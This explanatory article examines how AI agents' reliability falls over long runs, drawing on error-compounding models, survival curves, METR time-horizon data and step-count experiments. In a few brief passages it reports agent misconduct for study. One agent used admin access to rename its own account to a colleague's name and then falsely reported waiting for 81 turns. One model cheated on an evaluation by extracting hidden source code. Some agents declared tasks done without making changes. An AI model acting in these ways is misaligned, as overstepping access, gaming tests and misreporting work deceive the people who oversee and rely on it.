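# How AI agents lose reliability over long runs, and where to cut a run that is going wrong

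## What a long run is, and what can be cut from it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as running a command, editing a file or searching the web. Agents fail more often as tasks get longer, because an early mistake can ruin any later work that depends on it. Researchers measure how fast reliability falls with task length and test ways of cutting out the part of an attempt that went wrong.

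### The agent loop

The model writes some text, usually a little reasoning and then a request for an action. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Then the model writes again. Each turn of this loop is a step, which *Beyond Fluency* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes as a triple of reasoning, action and observation. The whole sequence of steps in one attempt at a task is a run, which research papers call a trajectory. When a model only reasons in writing and takes no outside actions, its text is a trace, which readers can also divide into steps.

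Later steps depend on earlier ones because the model keeps reading what it wrote before, and because its changes to files and the messages it sent persist. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, retell a run in a simulated software company that shows both effects. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

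A run's length depends partly on how well it goes. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty, so comparing long runs with short ones partly means comparing bad runs with good ones.

### The simplest model, and LeCun's use of it

Suppose a task needs n steps, each step comes out right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the run. Then

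success = p^n

If each step has a 99% chance of success, a run of 10 steps succeeds about 90% of the time and a run of 100 steps about 37%. The chance that a run succeeds falls below 50% at 69 steps.

Yann LeCun, of New York University and Meta, used this arithmetic to argue against language models in general. These models are autoregressive, meaning that they produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the ones before. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) argued that if every token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 - e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. He concluded that such models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He showed the same slide at Harvard in March 2024 (LeCun, 2024).

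The argument assumes that errors are independent and that no error is ever repaired. In a 2024 interview, LeCun conceded that independence is "a very strong assumption" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Fridman asked whether the model might be drawn toward the truth, since the training text presumably contains a lot of it. LeCun said no, because training can cover only a tiny part of the prompts that people might write. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists a constant error rate as a further assumption. He accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes the systems that people actually run.

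When steps are not independent, a run's chance of success can be higher or lower than the product rule predicts. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* with two steps that each succeed half the time. The product rule predicts that a quarter of runs will succeed. If one coin toss makes both steps succeed or fail together, half of the runs succeed. If the toss makes one step succeed exactly when the other fails, none do. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, they found that step errors clustered in the same runs and that the product rule underestimated the agents' reliability.

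The risk may not be the same for every token either. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that only about one token in ten really depends on distant context, and that these tokens determine whether an answer is correct. If their number grows more slowly than the length of the text, reliability also falls more slowly than LeCun's formula predicts. They based this argument on other people's findings and did not fit their model to data.

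For agents, the assumption that matters most is that errors are never repaired. A comment under the forum post *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* objected that a model reasoning in writing can put down a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer. Agents have more chances to correct themselves than chatbots, since a failed command usually returns an error message. Lin and colleagues note that any agent that retries a failed call or changes its plan already breaks the assumption. Some theoretical work still assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, including *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026).

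### Adding repair

Let e be the chance of an error at each step, and c the share of errors that the agent, or something checking on it, catches and fixes. Only the remaining errors do harm, so

success = (1 - e(1 - c))^n

With an error rate of 1% per step, the formula gives:

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 37% | under 0.01% |
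| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Fixing nine errors in ten raises the chance of success from 37% to about 90%, or, as the table shows, lets a run go on ten times as long with the same chance. LeCun's curve still applies, but it falls more slowly. As long as c stays fixed below 100%, any agent will fail if the run is long enough.

The formula treats repair as immediate, but Wang and colleagues model errors that can linger. In their model, a run is clean, contaminated or failed for good. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repair, about 10% of runs have not failed for good after 100 steps. If contaminated runs also have a 25% chance of repair at each step, the figure rises to about 60%. The probabilities are illustrative, but the result agrees with the simpler formula.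 Repair is five times as likely as permanent failure, so five in six errors are repaired, and the formula gives (1 - 0.03/6)^100, or 61%.

In practice, c seems to depend on whether the error is visible. *SWE-agent* (2024), a paper on an early coding agent, reports that 90.5% of the agent's attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after one edit had failed. That is still a fair rate of repair, but a code checker flagged each badly formed edit at once. Without outside help, the rates are much lower. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison of three older models in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest model corrected only 16.7%. With c at 16.7%, the 37% in the table would rise only to 43%. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) likewise finds that agents seldom recover from a first mistake and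 rarely detect it.

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and found no response to an error that fully removed the fault that led to the failure. These runs cannot be used to estimate c, because a sample of failed runs leaves out every run that repair saved.

### Hazard rate and survival curve

A single error rate per step does not describe a run well when errors can cluster and agents can repair them. Researchers borrow two terms from survival analysis, the branch of statistics for studying how long patients or machines last. The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step, or in the next minute, given no failure so far. The survival curve shows the share of runs that have not failed after each step.

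If 1,000 runs have a constant hazard of 1% per step, about ten fail at the first step. About 605 are left after 50 steps, and about six of those fail at the next step, because the hazard is the same but fewer runs remain. With a constant hazard, the survival curve is p^n, where p is the chance of surviving each step (here 0.99) and n is the number of steps. The curve drops faster than this if the hazard rises during a run. If the hazard falls, the curve flattens, and a run that has already lasted a while is less likely to fail at its next step than a new run is. The evidence on whether real agents have a constant hazard is mixed.

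Multiplying the chances of getting through each step gives the correct chance of completing the run even when errors depend on each other, because each step's hazard is the chance of failing there given that the earlier steps went well. However, estimates for late steps rely on few runs. If 100 runs each have a 1% hazard per step, about 13 are left after 200 steps, and the hazard at that point has to be estimated from those 13.

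The point at which a run counts as failed is also a choice. One option that Lin and colleagues discuss is to count it as failed once no continuation could succeed. Knowing when that happens would help anyone deciding whether to cut a run, but nobody can identify the moment while the run is in progress.

### Four things to cut

A cut point is the step after which someone stops a run, discards its output, or sets that output aside for review. The prefix is what comes before that point, and the tail is what comes after. "Cutting" can mean any of four operations, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

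The most obvious cut is to stop the run. A rule against waiting more than five turns would have prevented most of the 81 turns taken by the agent in the chat, but it would not have undone the account's name change. After stopping a run, the operator can give up, hand the task to a person, or order a cold restart, in which an agent begins the task again with nothing carried over.

One can cut the end off a finished reasoning trace and have the model continue or answer from there. This is the cleanest cut, because written reasoning changes nothing outside itself. Sinha and colleagues propose a similar cut while an agent is still working. A gate would score each piece of reasoning, and the system would discard and regenerate a weak one before the agent acts on it. Their position paper reports no test of the idea.

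Cutting can also mean undoing the latest changes to the work product, for example by returning a code base to a checkpoint (a saved earlier state). For each of 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues asked whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough. It would have been in 35. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, which the restored agent would have followed again. Anthropic's Claude made these judgments from the logs, and nobody reran the agents to check them. Restoring a saved state also can't take back a message that someone else has already received.

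Finally, one can leave the work alone and shorten the history that the model reads. This might help because old errors stay in the history and may cause new ones, an effect known as self-conditioning. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches how this could raise the error rate step by step, but does not fit the sketch to data. However, the history also contains information the model needs. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine models, none of them recent, the same operations with the full history and with a shortened history plus a note of the current state. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about a third with the full history and by about half with the shortened one.

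Research on fixing bugs in Python programs suggests the same. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) compares second attempts with and without a record of the failed first attempt. Without the record, 30.9% of retries ended with no source file edited, often because the agent declared the task done, compared with 13.8% when the agent had the full transcript. The record made less difference among retries that edited a file the real fix had changed, where 44.3% passed without it and 46.4% to 53.0% passed with it, depending on its form. Every version of the record opened with a notice that the previous attempt had not passed, so part of the benefit may come from that notice.

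### Two ways to be wrong

Any cut can discard sound work or leave an error in place. Lin and colleagues express the choice of whether to step in as the expected result of stepping in now minus the expected result of letting the run continue. The chance of failure alone is not enough to decide. A run that has opened the wrong file and a run that is about to email the wrong person may be equally likely to fail, but stepping in may matter more for the second.

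Suppose, under the simple model, that an agent has finished 80 steps of a 100-step task, with 99% reliability per step and no repair. Continuing succeeds 82% of the time if those 80 steps are sound, and never if they contain an error. A cold restart succeeds 37% of the time in either case, but repeats 80 steps of work. Restarting therefore raises the odds of success only if the chance that the existing work is sound is below about 45%. That is also the chance that any 80 steps at 99% contain no errors, so an operator who knows nothing about this particular run gains nothing by restarting it.

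Knowing where the error lies changes that. If it came at step 61, cutting back to step 60 leaves 40 steps to do and a 67% chance of success. Cutting back to step 30 discards 30 good steps and lowers the chance to 49%. Cutting back to step 70 keeps the error, and the run fails. In this model, cutting too late is therefore worse than cutting too early, though a late cut would do less harm if the agent could repair its errors.

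Cutting too late is also the easier mistake to make. In the 88 failed runs that Wang and colleagues took from one public collection, the fault typically entered about 18% of the way through, and the symptom appeared only after another two thirds of the run. In 37 of the 88, the fault came before the step that human annotators had marked as decisive, so cutting back to that step would have kept the fault.

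## METR's task-length data: does the risk of failure stay constant?

Most of the argument over whether agents have a constant hazard rate draws on data from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. Other researchers have since tried to estimate a hazard rate from the same data. The data are evidence against a single constant hazard rate for all tasks, but they don't show whether an agent's hazard rate falls or rises during a run.

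### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by timing people who do it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. If METR has no successful attempt, a researcher usually estimates the time.

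METR then runs each agent six times on every task, with limits on time and the amount of text. Software grades each run as a pass or a fail, and people review any passes that look like cheating.

The last step is to fit a curve to the success rates. The formula that METR (2026) set out in March is equivalent to

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%, which works out as h × (1/4)^(1/β).

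The curve has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. In a note that METR (2026) published in January, one of the original paper's main authors pointed out that an agent that gets better at very hard tasks can have a lower 80% horizon as a result, because the whole curve becomes flatter.

A five-hour horizon means that the agent has an even chance of completing work that would take a person five hours. It is often misread as the time an agent can work alone, but agents usually finish much faster than people do. The tasks are mostly software and research engineering. With the same method, METR found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight.

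### The 2026 figures

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 6, 2026. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, and the last column is the 80% horizon divided by the 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) | 0.19 |
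| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min (52–159) | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min (24–109) | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) | 0.18 |

The file had no figures for models released after April 2026, so the strongest current models are missing.

The ranges are wide partly because METR has few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. That warning applies to the figure for Claude Mythos Preview.

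Cheating also makes the horizon hard to measure. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. If cheating is counted as failure, as METR usually does, the 50% horizon is 11.3 hours (5 to 40). Leaving those runs out gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400), because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

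### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, noticed that a much simpler curve fitted the original data about as well as METR's. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

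success = 0.5^(t/h)

The 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

This is the product rule p^n, with minutes of human work in place of steps. Ord took the fit as a sign that agents failed by the same mechanism, with subtasks as the steps, and that they were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

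One can test the hypothesis with METR's two horizons. To find the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, set 0.5^(t/h) equal to 0.8 and take logarithms:

t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32

If the hazard is constant, any agent's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Its 90% horizon should be about a seventh of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth.

The best model in the original data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged this close enough to the constant-hazard prediction, given the noise. He had drawn his curves over METR's charts without a formal statistical comparison, and he called for one. He also noted that people did not fit the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time on twelve-hour tasks, well above what a constant hazard would predict.

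### Hamilton's Weibull fit

In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with the Weibull distribution, a standard survival curve in which the hazard can rise or fall:

success = exp(-(t/λ)^k)

The scale parameter λ stretches or shrinks the curve along the time axis, and the shape parameter k controls how the hazard changes. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls. The hazard is proportional to t^(k-1), so with k = 0.6 it drops by about a quarter each time t doubles.

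Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. The best models clustered between 0.6 and 0.9, and people had a k of about 0.37. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but their k was no lower than that of weaker models. He warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the two parameters are correlated and the weaker models had mostly failed straight away.

On February 4, 2026, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate after all. He changed his mind because the Weibull shape parameter, k, came out significantly below 1 for every model, usually near 0.6. He did not rely on the Weibull curve's better fit, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

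With a Weibull curve, the 80% horizon divided by the 50% horizon is (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5)^(1/k). For k = 0.6 that is 0.32^(1/0.6), or about 0.15. An agent with a given 50% horizon is then less reliable on short tasks than Ord first thought, and more reliable on long ones. For a 50% horizon of five hours, the two assumptions give:

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
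| 80% horizon | 97 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Success on 10-hour tasks | 25% | 35% |
| Success on 20-hour tasks | 6% | 20% |

The figures in the 99% row are only rough, because they depend heavily on which curve is used. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's and found that each fitted seven of the models better than the other did. METR's curve fitted slightly better in a joint analysis. The two nearly coincide where success is between 20% and 80%, but differ outside that range. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. Determining which curve is right would take far more data than anyone has. METR's January note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than one in a hundred of them faulty.

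### Both predictions against the current ratios

The six ratios in METR's 2026 data range from 0.10 to 0.23 and average 0.17. All are below Ord's original 0.32, and four are within 0.04 of 0.15, the ratio that corresponds to k = 0.6. The equivalent values of k range from 0.49 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.78 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

METR's own curve, like Hamilton's, has a falling hazard for all six models. With METR's formula, the hazard falls throughout whenever β is 1 or less, and β is below 1 whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for all six. The choice between the two curves still matters a lot for the 99% horizon.

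It is harder to say how far below 0.32 the true ratio lies, because the estimate depends on details of the fit. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and METR's curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve the model's record. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The ratio therefore rose from 0.10 to at least 0.22, although no result on a longer task had changed.

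Errors in the task lengths also flatten the curve. If a two-hour task is listed as taking six hours, an agent's success on it looks like success on long work, and the reverse happens when METR underestimates a length. METR reckons that four in five of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. It tried to remove the effect of these errors by adding more noise to the lengths, measuring how the horizons moved, and extrapolating back to lengths without errors. For Claude Opus 4.6, the corrected horizons from four curves have ratios between 0.17 and 0.20, which closes less than half of the gap to 0.32. METR stresses that this extrapolation is very uncertain.

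METR also tested which curves best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The best predictor used the same slope for all models and let only the horizon vary. Its ratio is about 0.19, which corresponds to a k of about 0.7. The low figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in the table is therefore probably noise. Noise may also explain a puzzle that Ord mentions. He expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value, because its 50% horizon was so much more impressive than its 80% horizon, but Hamilton's fit did not show this.

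A ratio of around 0.2 is the most reasonable reading, and a single constant hazard does not produce it. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks because they all attempted the same tasks, and anything peculiar about those tasks would push all the ratios in the same direction.

### How a mixture of tasks lowers the hazard

Hamilton took a k below 1 to mean that agents "get better over time" within a task. Ord had already given another explanation in a 2025 footnote, which is that some tasks may be easier than others per minute of human work. If so, the hazard could be constant within each task and still appear to fall when one fits a single curve to all of them.

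Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. In each hour of human work, the agent has a constant 5% chance of failing on an easy task and a constant 50% chance on a hard one. The last column shows the hazard an analyst would calculate for each hour by comparing the pooled success rate at one length with the pooled rate at a length one hour shorter.

| Task length | Success, easy tasks | Success, hard tasks | Success, pooled | Apparent hazard in the last hour |
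| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| 2 hours | 90% | 25% | 57.6% | 20.5% |
| 3 hours | 86% | 13% | 49.1% | 14.8% |
| 4 hours | 81% | 6% | 43.9% | 10.7% |
| 8 hours | 66% | 0.4% | 33.4% | 5.5% |

The apparent hazard falls by four fifths. At one hour, many of the successes still come from hard tasks, which have a high risk of failure in the next hour. By eight hours, almost all of them come from easy tasks, so the pooled hazard has dropped to just above 5%. For this mixture, the 80% horizon is 0.23 of the 50% horizon, the same ratio as Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Making the hard tasks harder, with an 80% chance of failure per hour, lowers the ratio to 0.19.

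METR's tasks do vary in this way. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes its 50% horizon at the time, 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 solved about a third of these tasks on every run, another third on none, and the remaining third on only some runs. If every task had the same constant hazard, GPT-5 would have had a 63% chance of solving a 90-minute task and a 40% chance of solving a three-hour one. All six runs would then have succeeded on fewer than 7% of the tasks, and all six would have failed on fewer than 5%.

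So tasks of the same length differ enormously in how hard they are for an agent, and some of the fall in the hazard must come from pooling them. Nobody has shown that pooling explains all of it. The hazard could even rise within each task, since enough variation between tasks can hide that rise.

The comparison with people has the same problem, and it may be worse, because METR's human results pool different people as well as different tasks. Ord pointed out that if each person had a constant hazard but some were more skilled than others, the combined curve would still fall more slowly than an exponential. Hamilton suggests that people correct their errors better than agents do. That may be true, but a k of 0.37 is not good evidence for it.

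Whether to cut a run depends partly on which explanation is right. In the example of easy and hard tasks, if a run is still sound after four hours' worth of human work, there is about a 93% chance that the task is an easy one, so the operator can expect the next hour to be fairly safe. But the agent has not improved, and a new agent starting the same task would face the same low risk per hour. A cold restart would only mean repeating the work and facing the risk of failure again while doing so. If the hazard had fallen because the agent had learned how to handle the task, a restart would also lose that learning and bring back the higher risk of the early hours.

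### What human time leaves out

We can't tell from METR's data which of these explanations is right, because the data include only whether each run passed and the length of its task, not when a run went wrong. The "hazard in the fourth hour" comes from comparing different tasks, some three hours long and others four. An agent that fails an eight-hour task may have misread the instructions in its first minute. Wang and colleagues had to go through the logs to find that their failed runs typically went wrong less than a fifth of the way through.

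Human hours are also a poor measure of the length of an agent's run. According to METR, agents take fewer actions than people, partly because they often write a piece of code in one go. One hour of human work may therefore correspond to a single agent step, and another to fifty. A constant risk per step could then look like a rising or falling risk per hour, depending on how the steps were spread across those hours.

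Longer tasks can also involve different kinds of work. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR excludes the tasks whose details are public. Most of the difference comes from a few machine-learning optimisation problems. On four of these, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs, against 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. A few long tasks that happen to suit a model can raise its success rate on long tasks, making the hazard appear to fall.

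Hamilton wrote "task time/difficulty" throughout because METR's data do not separate the two. Longer work may not always be harder for agents. METR's January note mentions SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs on which OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should be a decent guide to the hours a job takes, and the note's author did not know why the correlation was missing.

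Separating the effect of length from that of difficulty requires tasks that differ only in length. METR deliberately leaves such tasks out. It considers a thousand one-hour mathematics problems to be a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split them up and work in parallel. This makes sense for measuring how much human work an agent can replace, but it rules out the comparison that would show how the risk of failure changes during a run. Researchers who have varied only the number of steps find that accuracy falls within single runs.

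## Tests that vary only the number of steps

Researchers can isolate the effect of run length on an agent only if every step of the task is equally hard. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used such a task, in which the model looks up numbers and adds them. They found that accuracy per step falls during a run, partly because the model reads its own earlier mistakes. Longer runs also failed more often in later experiments, but the results seem to conflict on whether a shorter history helps.

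### A running sum

The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between -99 and 99. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total. If the total is 57 and the next word's number is -64, the correct new total is -7. The model needs no outside knowledge and doesn't have to plan, because the prompt supplies the dictionary and each turn supplies the next word.

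Sinha and colleagues tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, ranging in size from 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models had to answer without first reasoning in writing. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

The errors come from carrying a value forward while doing something else. Models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they did only half of the step, either looking up words or adding pairs of numbers. When they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running sum, accuracy slowly declined, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

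The paper also turns the product rule p^n around. If accuracy per step is a constant p and the model never repairs an error, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 14 | 4 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

Once accuracy is high, halving the error rate per step doubles the length of run a model can complete. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy gains less than one point on a test of single steps, but it can complete runs ten times as long. Scores on short tasks can level off while the length of task a model can complete keeps growing exponentially, which is the illusion the paper's title refers to.

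The formula is only an illustration, as Sinha and colleagues say, because p wasn't constant in their own experiment. Accuracy fell from turn to turn, even though they scored each answer against the total the model had given just before it, so that an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later answers wrong. If the model wrongly said 60 and then correctly added 5 to get 65, the second answer counted as right.

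### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy could fall because the text the model reads gets longer, or because that text contains more errors. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Every version of the history had the same number of turns, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

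With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Larger models lost less, and those with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still close to perfect at turn 100. But when the history contained errors, accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even for the largest models, so increasing model size did not eliminate self-conditioning.

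Sinha and colleagues suggest that this follows from how language models learn, though they did not look inside the models to check. Training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a page of wrong sums is another wrong sum. The same tendency lets a model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt.

Models trained to reason before answering behaved differently. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the history was wrong as when every one was correct. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, weakens the tendency to produce likely continuations of the text. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh. The reasoning traces did not refer back to earlier answers, which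 fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

The Gemma3 models, which are not trained to think step by step, made more errors after a history with errors in it even when told to think that way. Sinha and colleagues also told models to recheck the previous total before each new addition. This helped Gemma3 in the early turns, but the checks sooner used up its context window (the most text a model can read at once). The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing, and some of their mistakes were arithmetic errors in the checks.

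Reasoning also let models add far more numbers in a single turn. When all the words came in one message, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers without reasoning. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432, and GPT-5 could add 2,176, each with at least 80% accuracy. These were leading models in 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them.

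It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters in ordinary agent work. Sinha and colleagues searched other researchers' notes on failed runs for mentions of repeated mistakes. They judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 20% in GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants). These shares are probably too high, because an agent can also repeat a mistake if it misunderstood the task from the start.

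### Scoring the parts of a step separately

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which part of a step goes wrong. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored three abilities separately as Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, processed a ledger of 400 records. Each record held a short code and two numbers. The model had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy the code in capitals and add the two numbers. If the code had already appeared, it had to report a duplicate instead of the sum. Serval ran this 20 times on each of two computers, with similar results.

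On the first computer, the counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Error rates for copying and adding stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step. The hazard for duplicate recognition rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% per step after that.

Part of that rise comes from the test's design. A code can repeat after 150 or 300 steps only late in the run, and such repeats are harder to spot. The model missed 28 of the 160 distant repeats. It did not get worse at spotting codes that had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, missing 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The other late errors were false alarms, which rose from 1 in 3,860 new codes to 39 in 3,740, possibly because the model had more codes to keep apart. The hazard therefore rises partly because later steps are harder, whereas in METR's data a mix of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard appear to fall.

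When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the counter went wrong in all 20 runs on both computers, and on one of them 63% of all lines then had a wrong count. The irrelevant text hardly affected copying and adding. Added text can also help an agent with one part of its work while damaging another. A block that listed the codes already seen cut duplicate errors to about a quarter on one computer, but it also broke the counter in every run, and much sooner.

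Serval then altered one line of the history so that the count was 10 too high. All 20 runs continued from the wrong number and none corrected it. With a reminder of the true count before every message, all 20 returned to the correct count within two steps. A single reminder was less effective in runs that also contained the irrelevant text. Of 15 runs that received one after their first error, 8 recovered for at least five steps, and 4 of those later went wrong again. The reminders came from a script that had access to the correct count, which a working agent usually lacks.

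Serval's model kept adding one correctly to a wrong number, whereas in the running-sum experiment, Sinha and colleagues found that models made new mistakes more often. Serval thinks the count stayed correct for so long because each step only adds one, while each step of the running sum needs a lookup and an addition of two-digit numbers.

### Mittal: four tasks and nine models

Mittal used tasks that require keeping track of more than a single running number. In one, the model keeps several account balances and reports one of them at the end. In another, it follows one variable through a series of assignments, mixed with assignments to other variables. In a third, it applies a series of edits to a short string of characters. In the last, an agent follows a hidden chain and must call a tool at each link to find the next. The study covers 10,664 runs by nine models, most of them old, such as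 Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

Success fell with length on every task that was not trivial for the model. Among the tasks without tools, it fell fastest for string editing, where one wrong edit makes everything after it wrong, and slowest for following a variable. On the tool task, seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two links. With 16 links, the best success rate was 33%, and four models never succeeded. Some of these figures are erratic. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, fell from 100% at two links to 7% at four, then rose to 33% at 16. Every figure is close to a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 runs for each, so swings this large may be chance.

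Mittal also found that average accuracy per step in long runs fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal concluded that the hazard rises, but this doesn't follow, because the average includes steps after the first error, which a hazard rate excludes. According to Mittal, the first error tends to come about a third of the way through a run, and agents rarely recover from it. Average accuracy would therefore fall even if every run that was still free of errors faced the same risk at each step. Mittal's own curves point to a roughly constant hazard, since the geometric curve p^n fitted best of the three shapes compared in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The running-sum experiment is better evidence of real deterioration, because it scored each answer relative to the one before.

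In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models, collecting more than 3,100 runs, mainly from GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks into one. As tasks grew longer, success instead held fairly steady at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for web browsing and later for work with databases and operating systems. Under a constant hazard, success would fall fastest at the start, so the delayed drop suggests that the hazard rises after a certain length, although joined tasks may also be harder to plan.

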